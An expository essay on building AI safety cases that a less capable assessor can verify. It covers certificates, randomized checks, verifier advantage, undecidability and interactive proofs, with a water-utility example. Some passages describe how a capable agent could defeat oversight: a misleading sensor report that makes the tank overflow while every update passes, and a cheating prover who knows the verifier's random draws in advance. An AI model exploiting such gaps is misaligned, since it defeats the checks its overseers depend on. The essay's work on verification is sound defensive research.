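# Limiting Safety Case Claims to What a Weaker Assessor Can Verify

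## Safety cases when the system is more capable than its assessors

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system set out the evidence and reasoning that show it to be safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where failures can kill people. Companies in these industries once showed that a plant was safe by following product design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this did not push companies to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. Safety cases emerged as the alternative and have since spread to defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles.

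*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS online guidance on the safety of its equipment, reproduces a much-quoted definition from the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid in showing that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Valid means that the conclusion follows from the premises. Comprehensible means that somebody other than the author can follow the reasoning, and this condition is the hardest of the three to meet for a very capable AI system. Because the case covers one use in one setting, a controller that is safe on a reservoir may need a new case at a chemical works.

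For example, a water utility might have a tank that holds 100 cubic metres, fills at up to 2 cubic metres a minute and has an inlet valve that takes 5 minutes to close. The utility's *claim* is that the tank will not overflow. Its *evidence* is timed tests of the valve, the pump's rated flow, calibration records for the level sensor and the control program itself. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. At most 2 × 5 = 10 cubic metres can enter while the valve closes, so a controller that starts closing it as soon as the reading reaches 90 keeps the level at or below 100. The *assessor* is whoever decides whether to accept the case, here perhaps an engineer at the water regulator, who can redo the arithmetic, look at the test records and read the program.

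Buhl and colleagues stress two features that distinguish a safety case from other safety documentation. It must argue about outcomes, so a list of good tests is not enough. The system also counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The threshold for unacceptable risk can be a number. In an illustrative sketch for an AI system, they set it at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

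Besides evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, the ministry's guidance, ASEMS, calls for evidence that the requirements are the right ones, meaning that engineers derived them by thorough analysis. A utility that proved the overflow claim would still have to explain why it addressed overflow and not the risk of the tank running dry during a fire.

### Where frontier AI stands

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have begun to adopt safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments they can make into four categories. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system might cause one, but claims that surrounding measures, such as monitoring, would stop it. In a trustworthiness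 argument, the developer claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't. In a deference argument, people rely on AI advisers that they have reason to think are at least as credible as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the categories in that order as systems become more powerful.

While models were weak, safety cases relied mostly on the first category of argument. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so testing their capabilities was enough. It judged that full safety cases for significantly more advanced models were not yet possible because the necessary understanding did not exist. It planned to write "sketches"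 instead, which are detailed but partial cases that rely on guesses about experiments nobody has run. In a later research agenda, its alignment team, which works on keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions, wrote more bluntly that no known technical mitigation is reliable past artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Two years on, the leading developers were adopting the vocabulary of safety cases faster than the rigour. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 28 September the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational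 north star". It conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, since new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. By 18 November the company was reporting, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that safety cases were among its new processes. That is progress in procedure, but it does not show how good the arguments in the documents are.

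Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think the field should rebuild its approach on established safety-assurance practice. Some of the field's weaknesses probably come from neglecting that practice, and following it would fix them. But the practice developed with assessors who could, given enough time, understand the engineering. OpenAI's own leadership has doubts about whether assessors can always do this. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports a November post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

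### What a capability gap does to evidence

Suppose the utility hands the tank's control software to an AI agent that programs better than anyone who assesses it. The agent writes and ships the updates, and writes reports and messages to staff. The people who must decide whether the arrangement is safe are now *weaker assessors*, meaning that they could not have produced the agent's work and cannot fully follow it.

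Inspection is the first check to weaken, because the regulator's engineer cannot tell from reading an update whether it is right. Human contractors also write code that is hard to read, but the utility can pay another contractor of equal skill to review it. Here only other AI systems have equal skill, and relying on them is a deference argument, which needs its own evidence that the advisers are trustworthy. The engineer can still run the update on cases where the right answer is known and trust it on the rest. In a talk called *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of UK AISI said that developers do much the same when they train models on tasks where they can verify the answers, use them on tasks where they can't, and hope that it works out.

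The written argument loses value too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise. AI-generated documents can look coherent with no human understanding behind them. Suppose, for illustration, that a human engineer can write a convincing case for 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. An assessor who starts at even odds and finds the case convincing should then be 80 per cent confident in the claim. If a much abler writer can convince the assessor of 95 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones, that confidence should be just over 51 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a convincing case is when the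 claim is true than when it is false, and a sufficiently able writer can bring that ratio close to one.

Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they understand what they are approving, in a written statement backed by tests of whether they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. This would expose an official who had signed a case without reading it. The team has designed such tests but not yet tried them, and testing officials will not enable them to understand material that is beyond them. The team seems to accept this, since one of its findings is that recognizing an inability to understand a highly advanced AI may itself be useful.

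Third, the search for failures becomes weaker evidence. Much of the evidence in a safety case is negative, in that a red team, a group whose job is to break the system, tried and failed. UK AISI points out that such a result counts only alongside a positive argument that the team had the incentive and the ability to succeed. Clymer and colleagues build the same premise into the inability argument, which requires the red team to be competitive with the users and with the AI system itself at finding routes to disaster. That premise is the first to fail when the system is more capable than the red team. Running more tests does not make up for this. If the tank's sensor reports a whole number from 0 to 100 once a minute, an hour allows about 10<sup>120</sup> different sequences of readings in principle, and a program with a memory could treat any one of them as special. Random testing gives good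 evidence about common sequences but almost none about the rare input that sets off a disastrous response, which Clymer and colleagues call a black swan, or about conditions that change after the tests end.

Assessors overlooked problems long before AI. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who examined the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and proposed "risk cases" to focus assessors on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a risk case to set against the developer's safety case. This is a sensible reform, but the independent experts would also be less capable than the system.

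### Restricting the claim and restricting the use

One response is to put into the safety case only *restricted claims*, which a weaker assessor can verify. For the water utility, that means replacing "the agent is safe" with "every update it ships starts closing the valve at a reading of 90 or more". The first claim covers everything the agent might do, in code or in words, and nobody at the utility or the regulator could confirm it. The second concerns only the updates and how they behave under one condition. The agent could attach a certificate to each update, meaning evidence that a simple procedure can confirm whoever produced it, and the engineer would not need to understand how the update works. Claims can also be restricted in other ways. For example, a safety case built on debate between AI systems claims only a bounded rate of error.

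The difficulty then moves to the step from the restricted claim to safety. Google DeepMind met a similar difficulty in its safety case for internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model's goals were the intended ones. It claimed only that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It argued that such harm requires both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and that tests indicated the model lacked at least one of these.

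*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the work of six people who spent about a day a week for three months checking the safety case. They could challenge its premise about what severe harm requires without catching the model doing anything. In July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 a botched code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to a privileged channel and a failure of ordinary checks. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold at losses of $1 billion. Knight Capital falls short of it, but CrowdStrike, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, exceeds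 it. Both incidents were accidents, so they leave open how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need against alert colleagues, but they count heavily against DeepMind's assertion that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

The tank's agent has a privileged channel, and it has others that the valve claim doesn't cover. It could send the night operator a message recommending manual control. It could also report, mistakenly or otherwise, that the level sensor reads 10 too high. If a technician then lowered the sensor's readings by 10, the program would close the valve at a true level of 100, with up to 10 cubic metres still to flow in. The tank would overflow even though every update satisfied the claim.

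Rewriting the claim does nothing to prevent this. If the utility replaces "the agent is safe" with the sentence about the valve, the agent still ships the same updates and sends the same messages. The claim is better supported, but the tank is just as likely to overflow. To change that, the utility has to restrict the agent's use, meaning what it allows the agent to do, with which tools and for whom. For example, it could take away the agent's access to email or require a person to approve each change to the sensor.

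Restrictions on use create problems that a restricted claim doesn't. The ministry's guidance covers these problems under caveats, the conditions attached when a project goes ahead with incomplete safety information. It tells the responsible official to ask how the people concerned will learn of a limitation, how anyone will enforce it, whether it creates new hazards, and whether several limitations might interact badly. All of these problems arise at the tank. An agent that cannot message staff cannot warn them of a failing pump. If the utility also blocks every update that fails a check, a needed repair may sit in the queue without anyone knowing.

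The claim that "every update it ships starts closing the valve at a reading of 90 or more" depends on restricting which updates the agent can install. If the agent can install any update, the claim is a forecast of its future behaviour, which a weaker assessor has no good way to check. If the utility's systems refuse any update without a valid certificate, the claim describes that certificate check, which is small enough for the engineer to examine. The agent's messages to staff go through no such check, so the utility must find another claim about them that it can verify, close the channel, or accept a risk that its safety case does not address.

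## What makes a claim checkable by a weaker assessor

The engineer at the water utility can rely on a certificate without understanding the update that comes with it, as long as the engineer can confirm that the certificate is valid and validity guarantees that the claim is true. Computer scientists studied this arrangement long before anyone proposed it for advanced AI. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that take an input x and return an answer y and a certificate w. A separate, much simpler program, the *checker*, reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects the answer. The user has to trust the checker but not the program that produced the answer.

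A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, whatever certificate comes with it. Some checkers meet a weaker standard, accepting a false claim only with a stated small probability. A checker is *complete* if every true claim has some certificate that it accepts, so an honest *prover*, the party arguing for the claim, can always succeed. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. Soundness matters more than completeness to a weaker assessor, who cannot tell an honest prover from a dishonest one and so needs a guarantee that covers both. An incomplete checker would make the utility lose some good updates, while an unsound one could let the tank overflow.

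### A certificate for "no"

Suppose the utility has 200 pumps and two power supplies. Some pairs of pumps must not share a supply, so that one power failure can't stop both. The utility asks its AI agent to assign each pump to a supply, and the agent replies that no assignment satisfies the rules.

If the agent had produced an allocation, the engineer could have checked it against each pair on the list. If the agent only answers "no", the engineer has 2<sup>200</sup> possible allocations to rule out, more than 10<sup>60</sup>. But the agent can attach a short certificate to its answer. For example, the forbidden pairs might include A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A. If pump A goes on the first supply, B must go on the second, C on the first, D on the second and E on the first. E and A can't share a supply, so no allocation works, however the other 195 pumps are arranged.

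In graph theory terms, the pumps are vertices, the forbidden pairs are edges, and an allocation is a two-colouring, which gives the two ends of every edge different colours. The certificate is an odd cycle, a loop with an odd number of edges. The checker confirms that the edges are in the graph, form a loop and are odd in number.

The engineer only has to see that an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring, which is the soundness half. As McConnell and colleagues point out, the engineer need not know the completeness half, which is that every graph with no two-colouring contains an odd cycle. Whoever writes the program that looks for the cycle has to establish that. One such program colours a pump red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red and so on. If two linked pumps end up with the same colour, it traces back the chain of pumps through which each got its colour until the two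 chains meet. The chains are either both even or both odd in length, so together with the link they make an odd cycle.

### Checkable, true, tested, understandable, persuasive

A program can establish that a claim is true even when nobody has a quick way to check it. In 2010, for example, McConnell and colleagues knew of programs that could recognize a network that stays connected after any two nodes fail, in time proportional to the network's size. The fastest program they knew that also supplied a certificate took time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, or about 10<sup>12</sup> steps for a million nodes, ignoring constant factors. They call finding a suitable certificate an art form that is still developing. Whether an assessor can check a claim therefore depends partly on what mathematicians have discovered so far.

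A tester runs a program on inputs whose right answers are already known, and learns little about how it handles other inputs. A certificate lets the user check the program's answer to any input, including one that nobody anticipated, but each certificate covers only one answer and does not fix any bugs in the program. The claim narrows from "this program is correct" to "this answer is correct", much as the utility's claim narrowed from the agent to its updates.

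The user must also understand why a valid certificate makes the answer right, even if the program itself is far beyond their competence. Mehlhorn, in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, wants this to be clear "even to a dummy". McConnell and colleagues informally require that the certificate be easy to check and that the reason it proves the answer be simple. They describe two cheats, each of which meets only one requirement. A program could offer a complete log of its computation as the certificate. The log is easy to check step by step, but it shows that the answer is right only if the program is right, which was the original question. Alternatively, the checker could ignore the certificate and solve the problem again. The reasoning is then simple, but the check is as hard as the task. An AI agent's record of its own reasoning resembles the log, because an assessor may be able to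 confirm that the agent went through those steps and still not know whether they lead to a true conclusion.

An argument can persuade experts and still be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published, in good faith, a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The theorem is true, and it now has a formal proof, written so that a computer can confirm every step. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, cite a 300-line program that checks proofs in Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, in time proportional to the length of the proof. They would let AI write programs and proofs, but not the checker. However persuasive the prover is, such a checker will reject an invalid proof unless the checker has a bug. The assessor could still be misled if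 the theorem is not the one they had in mind.

### A check that tosses coins

Some checkers use randomness to greatly reduce computation, accepting a tiny chance of error. Suppose the agent, while simulating pressure in the utility's pipes, multiplies two matrices A and B, each a table of numbers with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and reports the product C. Recomputing C by the schoolbook method takes 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications, 10,000 for each of its 10<sup>8</sup> entries. Faster methods exist, but lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe them as very involved, with large constant factors.

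In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a check that takes much less computation. The checker tosses a coin 10,000 times to make a list x of 0s and 1s. It computes Bx, multiplies the result by A to get A(Bx), and then computes Cx. It accepts if A(Bx) and Cx agree. Each of the three steps multiplies a matrix by a list, which takes 10<sup>8</sup> multiplications, so a trial takes 3 × 10<sup>8</sup>. The total is small because multiplying in this order avoids forming the product AB.

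If C is correct, it always passes, because A(Bx) is the same as (AB)x. If C is wrong, the table of errors, D = AB − C, has a nonzero entry d in some column j, and the check misses the error only if Dx is all zeros. Suppose the checker has tossed every coin except the jth. The row containing d then adds up to some number s if the last coin gives 0, and to s + d if it gives 1. At most one of these totals is zero, so the check catches the error with a chance of at least one half.

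The trials are independent, so the chance that a wrong product passes k of them is at most 2<sup>−k</sup> (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). Twenty trials reduce this chance to at most 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million, and take 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> multiplications, 0.6 per cent of the number needed to recompute the product. The same number of multiplications would recompute only 600,000 of the 100 million entries, so spot checks would miss a single wrong entry more than 99 per cent of the time.

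The bound holds whoever produced C. An assessor who starts at even odds and sees C pass twenty trials should be more than 99.9999 per cent confident in it. A written safety case from a capable enough author could leave the same assessor at little better than even odds, but here arithmetic limits the chance that a false claim passes. The bound does require that the agent not know the coin tosses before it commits to C. If it knew that the jth toss would give 0, it could fill column j of C with any numbers without changing Cx. The assessor therefore has to trust the source of randomness as well as the checker.

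### Showing ability and showing absence

A prover needs only one example to show that a system can do something. For instance, someone can check the claim that the agent can write a working exploit for the utility's billing software by running the exploit. A claim that the agent never does something covers every input it might receive, so no single example can establish it.

Most safety claims are of this universal kind, including those in trustworthiness, control and inability arguments. "The system cannot do X" means that no prompt, tool or extra training would bring X out, not just that the system failed a test. A system that succeeds at a task has shown that it can do it, but one that fails may have been badly prompted or may have failed on purpose.

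Statements about absence do sometimes have short certificates, as the odd cycle shows by eliminating more than 10<sup>60</sup> allocations with five pairs of pumps. McConnell and colleagues describe several problems in which both answers come with evidence:

| Problem | Evidence that a solution exists | Evidence that none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Two-colouring a graph | The colouring | An odd cycle |
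| Solving a set of linear equations | The solution | Multipliers that combine the equations into a contradiction |
| Finding a word in a text | Its position | One mismatched letter for each possible position |
| Making a logical formula true | The values that make it true | A step-by-step refutation, which may be exponentially long |

The equations x + y = 3 and 2x + 2y = 7 illustrate the second row. They have no solution, because subtracting twice the first from the second gives 0 = 1. The certificate is the pair of multipliers −2 and 1, which rules out infinitely many candidate solutions. In the last row, each line of the evidence is still easy to check, but there may be too many lines. Nobody knows whether every formula with no solution has a short certificate of some kind, but most specialists expect that some don't.

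The short certificates all rely on structure that somebody had to discover. Nobody has found comparable structure for the claim "the agent never sends the night operator a harmful message", and "harmful" has no mathematical definition. Interaction can help with some universal statements, because a verifier who can ask a prover unpredictable questions can check claims that have no known short certificate.

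Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger case for proof by appealing to Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. The logic is right for a finite machine and an exact property, because a list of all the cases would itself be a proof. But the theorem puts no limit on the proof's length, and nobody will write or check one that goes through every possible sequence of readings from the tank's sensor. A safety property may therefore be provable in principle and still be impossible for any assessor to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro also write that absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence. This is too strong, because a competent search that finds nothing is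 some evidence.

### Is checking usually easier than producing?

Freivalds' test is a clear example of *verifier advantage*, which means that checking a result takes much less work or skill than producing it. Cook (2024) gives another example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible. Cook argues that generative AI's unreliability matters less where checking an output is far easier than producing it.

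Researchers who hope to delegate work to AI disagree about how often, outside mathematics, checking work is easier than producing it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. It is easier to recognize a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to see that a physics theory fits the known phenomena than to come up with it. A buyer can run experiments to find out whether a new graphics chip works without being able to design one. If this holds for AI research too, people could delegate much of the work of making AI safe and check the results.

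John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees, and his counterexample is a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. He thinks people generalize from problems whose solutions are easy to check, because those are the easiest to outsource and study. Peer review looks easier than writing papers partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. In many fields, he adds, most of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions to ask, and a buyer without expertise doesn't know them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that his best guess at the source of their disagreement is their different views on how easy verification is. If he granted that solutions are generally easy to verify, his views would mostly match Christiano's, including the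 view that delegation is fundamentally viable.

Christiano's answer to the halting example is that someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one whose halting is hard to determine, can ask for another that obviously halts. This is a good reply, and it amounts to demanding a certificate. A variation on Cook's example works the same way. Anyone can easily produce a number that is the product of exactly two large primes, and nobody knows a practical way to confirm this from the number alone, but whoever made the number can hand over the primes. The reply depends on the producer having a reason short enough to hand over. A human contractor usually has one, but a trained network may find a good answer without an explicit reason, and a dishonest producer may withhold the real reason.

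The argument about security flaws is harder to settle. Christiano concedes that an assessor would struggle to confirm that a large program has no flaws, but thinks it is easy to confirm a specific flaw once somebody points it out. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same point in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are bad at finding bugs in a big code base, but can much more easily evaluate a possible bug that a second model points out. As evidence, Christiano cites contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries he has looked at, laypeople could quickly see the trick once somebody explained it. Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to recognize, so it means little that they haven't seen any. Christiano's best answer is that software allows an independent test, because an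 attacker who claims to have found a flaw can carry out the attack.

Asking a second model to find flaws replaces the universal claim that the code has no flaws with a claim that one example can prove. But if the model finds nothing, it hasn't proved that the code has no flaws. A report of no flaws, whether from a model or a red team, is evidence only if whoever made it was able to find the flaws and willing to report them.

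Some of the disagreement concerns two different claims, that checking is easier than producing and that checking is easy. Christiano's defenders point out that he makes only the first. A buyer's failure to notice a defect in a refrigerator doesn't show that the buyer could have built a better one. Comparing the difficulty of checking and producing is the right test for deciding whether to delegate, but a safety case requires that the assessor be able to do the checking, however hard producing was. If a check takes a hundredth of the agent's skill and the assessor has a thousandth, the assessor can't do it.

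The tolerable error rate also depends on the stakes. Christiano thinks delegation can work if there is a meaningful probability of catching fraud. That seems right for most work, since a contractor who expects to lose the job nine times in ten if they cheat will probably not cheat. But if one bad update can flood a town, a check that misses one bad update in ten is not good enough. On the evidence so far, Christiano's position is convincing for ordinary work that people can inspect and redo, while Wentworth's is the safer assumption for universal claims about a system that might be trying to deceive its assessors.

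Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), describes in more detail how the work of checking a task compares with the work of doing it. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Checking can also take less work if somebody prepares for it, for example by writing an answer key or good test cases.

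Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, because developers can train a system on whatever they can score. This works best for tasks with an agreed standard of success and a fast check that works on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and can grade answers by degree. If Wei is right, AI systems will improve fastest on the tasks that assessors are already best able to check, and a developer's record on those tasks will be little evidence about the rest. Wei also writes that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly, though it takes a team of engineers years to build. A layperson can see that photographs load and messages arrive, but cannot check by clicking around that the site never leaks its users' passwords, because that is a universal claim.

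### What undecidability rules out

Wentworth's halting example is an instance of a general result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. It says that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

No procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell of every program whether it stops. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, so the procedure would be wrong about that program. It follows that no procedure can tell of every program whether it ever opens the tank's inlet valve. Given such a procedure, one could find out whether any program P stops by building a new program that simulates P without giving it access to the real valve,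 then opens the valve if P finishes. The new program opens the valve exactly if P stops, so the valve procedure would solve the halting problem.

An assessor can still establish what one particular program does. A program that contains no instruction for opening the valve and no means of creating one will never open it, and anyone can confirm this by reading the program. Rice's theorem applies to a procedure that must decide correctly for every program, including those written to defeat it. A checker that uses certificates does not have to do this, because it can reject any program whose certificate fails.

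Every sound checker for this claim rejects some harmless programs, whatever certificates come with them. Suppose instead that every program that never opens the valve had a valid certificate. Somebody could then determine whether any given program opens the valve by running it while trying all possible certificates in order of length, since eventually either the valve would open or a valid certificate would turn up. Rice's theorem rules out any method that works for every program. The utility can tolerate this limitation, provided that the agent can write useful controllers that the checker accepts. Proof-carrying code, in which software arrives with a proof that a small checker confirms, makes the same tradeoff.

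### Hasan's incompleteness argument

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a broader limit that would apply even to single outputs, however much computing power the assessor had. His argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

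Hasan's x is a record of one interaction, made up of the input, the system's output and the policy the output should obey, such as a minimum stopping distance for a vehicle. He assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all records of that length comply. His theorem is that, for any sound formal theory whose proofs a computer can list, once n is large enough the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies and K(x) is greater than n".

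Suppose the theory proved, for some string x, that no program shorter than n bits prints x, where n is one million. A program could search the theory's proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the x in it. If the search instructions took 10,000 bits, adding the number n, which takes about 20 bits, would give a program of roughly 10,020 bits that prints x. But the theory is sound, so what it proved is true, and no program shorter than a million bits prints x. This contradiction shows that the theory has no such proof.

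The theorem is correct, but its proof does not depend on what "complies" means. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory of this kind cannot prove "K(x) is greater than n" once n is large enough, and a theory that cannot prove one half of a conjunction cannot prove the whole. The proof would still work if "x complies" were replaced with "x contains an even number of 1s".

Hasan then draws the corollary that no fixed sound verifier can certify all the compliant records whose complexity exceeds any given bound. This does not follow, because a verifier can prove that x complies without proving anything about the complexity of x. The corollary is also false in general. Suppose a record complies exactly when its first bit is 0. Half of all records of every length comply, so Hasan's assumption holds. Any theory capable of elementary arithmetic can prove that each of them complies from its first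 bit alone, even if the other million bits are random. The same is true of Hasan's own example. If a record gives a car's speed, its braking power and its distance from an obstacle, a calculation can show whether it had room to stop, however irregular the rest of the record is.

Hasan proposes that each record carry its own proof of compliance, which a verifier can check efficiently. This remedy is reasonable because the corollary is wrong. If the corollary were true, some of the most complex compliant records would have no such proof in the verifier's system, and the remedy would fail for them.

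Under some policies, no sound verifier can prove every compliant output compliant. For example, if the output is a program and the policy is that it must never open the valve, every sound verifier will reject some programs that comply. This limit arises because the policy covers everything the program will ever do, and it does not depend on the concept of a record's complexity.

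## Interactive proofs and their trained versions

An interactive proof is an exchange in which the verifier asks the prover random questions before deciding whether to accept the claim, whereas a certificate is a single message from the prover.

Suppose the water utility has two unlabelled diagrams of pipe networks, each with 50 junctions, and its AI agent reports that they show different networks. To confirm this by brute force, the engineer would have to rule out about 3 × 10<sup>64</sup> ways of matching the junctions of one diagram to those of the other. Instead, the engineer can secretly toss a coin to pick a diagram, redraw it with the junctions shuffled at random, and ask the agent which diagram it came from. If the networks differ, a sufficiently able agent can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled drawing gives no information about the coin toss, so no agent can do better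 than guess. An agent making a false claim would therefore have a 2<sup>−20</sup> chance, about one in a million, of answering correctly in all 20 rounds of this test. The engineer can run the test without learning how the agent tells the networks apart.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai independently proposed a similar system that year. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) restates the standard definition, in which the verifier can toss coins but has limited computing time, while the prover has unlimited computing power. The completeness error is at most ε<sub>c</sub>, the soundness error is at most ε<sub>s</sub>, and the two bounds must add up to less than 1. Otherwise a verifier could ignore the prover and toss a coin, accepting true and false claims alike half the time. *Models That Prove Their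 Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) adds that the verifier must do less work than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the prover's job itself.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that such a verifier can check exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long the computer takes. The theorem is called IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. Plain certificates that a verifier can check quickly cover only the class NP. Most specialists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

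### The sum-check protocol

The main tool behind Shamir's theorem is a method for checking a very long sum. For example, a prover might claim that the values of the polynomial g = 2x<sub>1</sub>³ + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> add up to 12 over all eight ways of setting x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> to 0 or 1. Both parties calculate modulo a large prime p = 2<sup>61</sup> − 1 (about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>), keeping only the remainder after dividing by p.

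In the first round, the prover leaves x<sub>1</sub> as an unknown X and sums g over the four settings of x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>. The four values are 2X³, 2X³ + X, 2X³ and 2X³ + X + 1, so the prover sends their sum, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier evaluates this polynomial at X = 0 and X = 1, gets 1 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 12.

So far the verifier has checked only that the message is consistent with the claim. To test whether the message is the right polynomial, the verifier picks a random number between 0 and p − 1. Suppose it picks 2, although a real draw would nearly always be huge. The message equals 64 + 4 + 1 = 69 at 2, so the prover must now show that g adds up to 69 over the four settings of x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> when x<sub>1</sub> is 2.

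The prover's second message is X + 34, where X now stands for x<sub>2</sub>. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69. The verifier draws 5, where the message equals 39. The third message is 7X + 16, where X stands for x<sub>3</sub>. Its values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 23, which add up to 39. The verifier draws 7, where the message equals 65. All three variables are now fixed, so the verifier can calculate g(2, 5, 7) = 16 + 14 + 35 = 65 on its own. This matches the value of the third message, so the verifier accepts.

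Suppose a cheating prover claims that the sum is 13. The verifier would reject the true first message, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. The prover therefore sends 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12. The verifier draws 2, evaluates the polynomial there, and gets 71. The true value is 69, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It sends 3X + 34, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 71. The verifier draws 5 and gets 49, but the true value is 39. The prover sends 17X + 16, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 49. The verifier draws 7 and gets 135. It then calculates that g(2, 5, 7) is 65 and rejects the claim because the two values don't match.

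A cheating prover escapes detection only if the verifier draws a number at which the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. The first message here is a cubic polynomial and the other two are linear, so the chance of escape is at most (3 + 1 + 1)/p, or about 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. For v variables, each appearing with degree at most d, the bound is vd/p, and the verifier can make it arbitrarily small by choosing a larger prime p.

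For the bound to hold, the verifier must reject any message whose degree is higher than g allows, since a polynomial of high enough degree can agree with the true one almost everywhere. As in Freivalds' test, it must also keep each draw secret until the prover has committed to a message. A cheater who knew that the first draw would be 2 could send 8X³ − X² + 4X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, but at 2 it has the true value, 69, so the cheater could answer honestly from then on without being caught.

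### Checking that no input violates a formula

The verifier saves no work with three variables, because it could add up the eight numbers itself. With 100 variables, the sum has 2<sup>100</sup> terms, more than 10<sup>30</sup>, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g.

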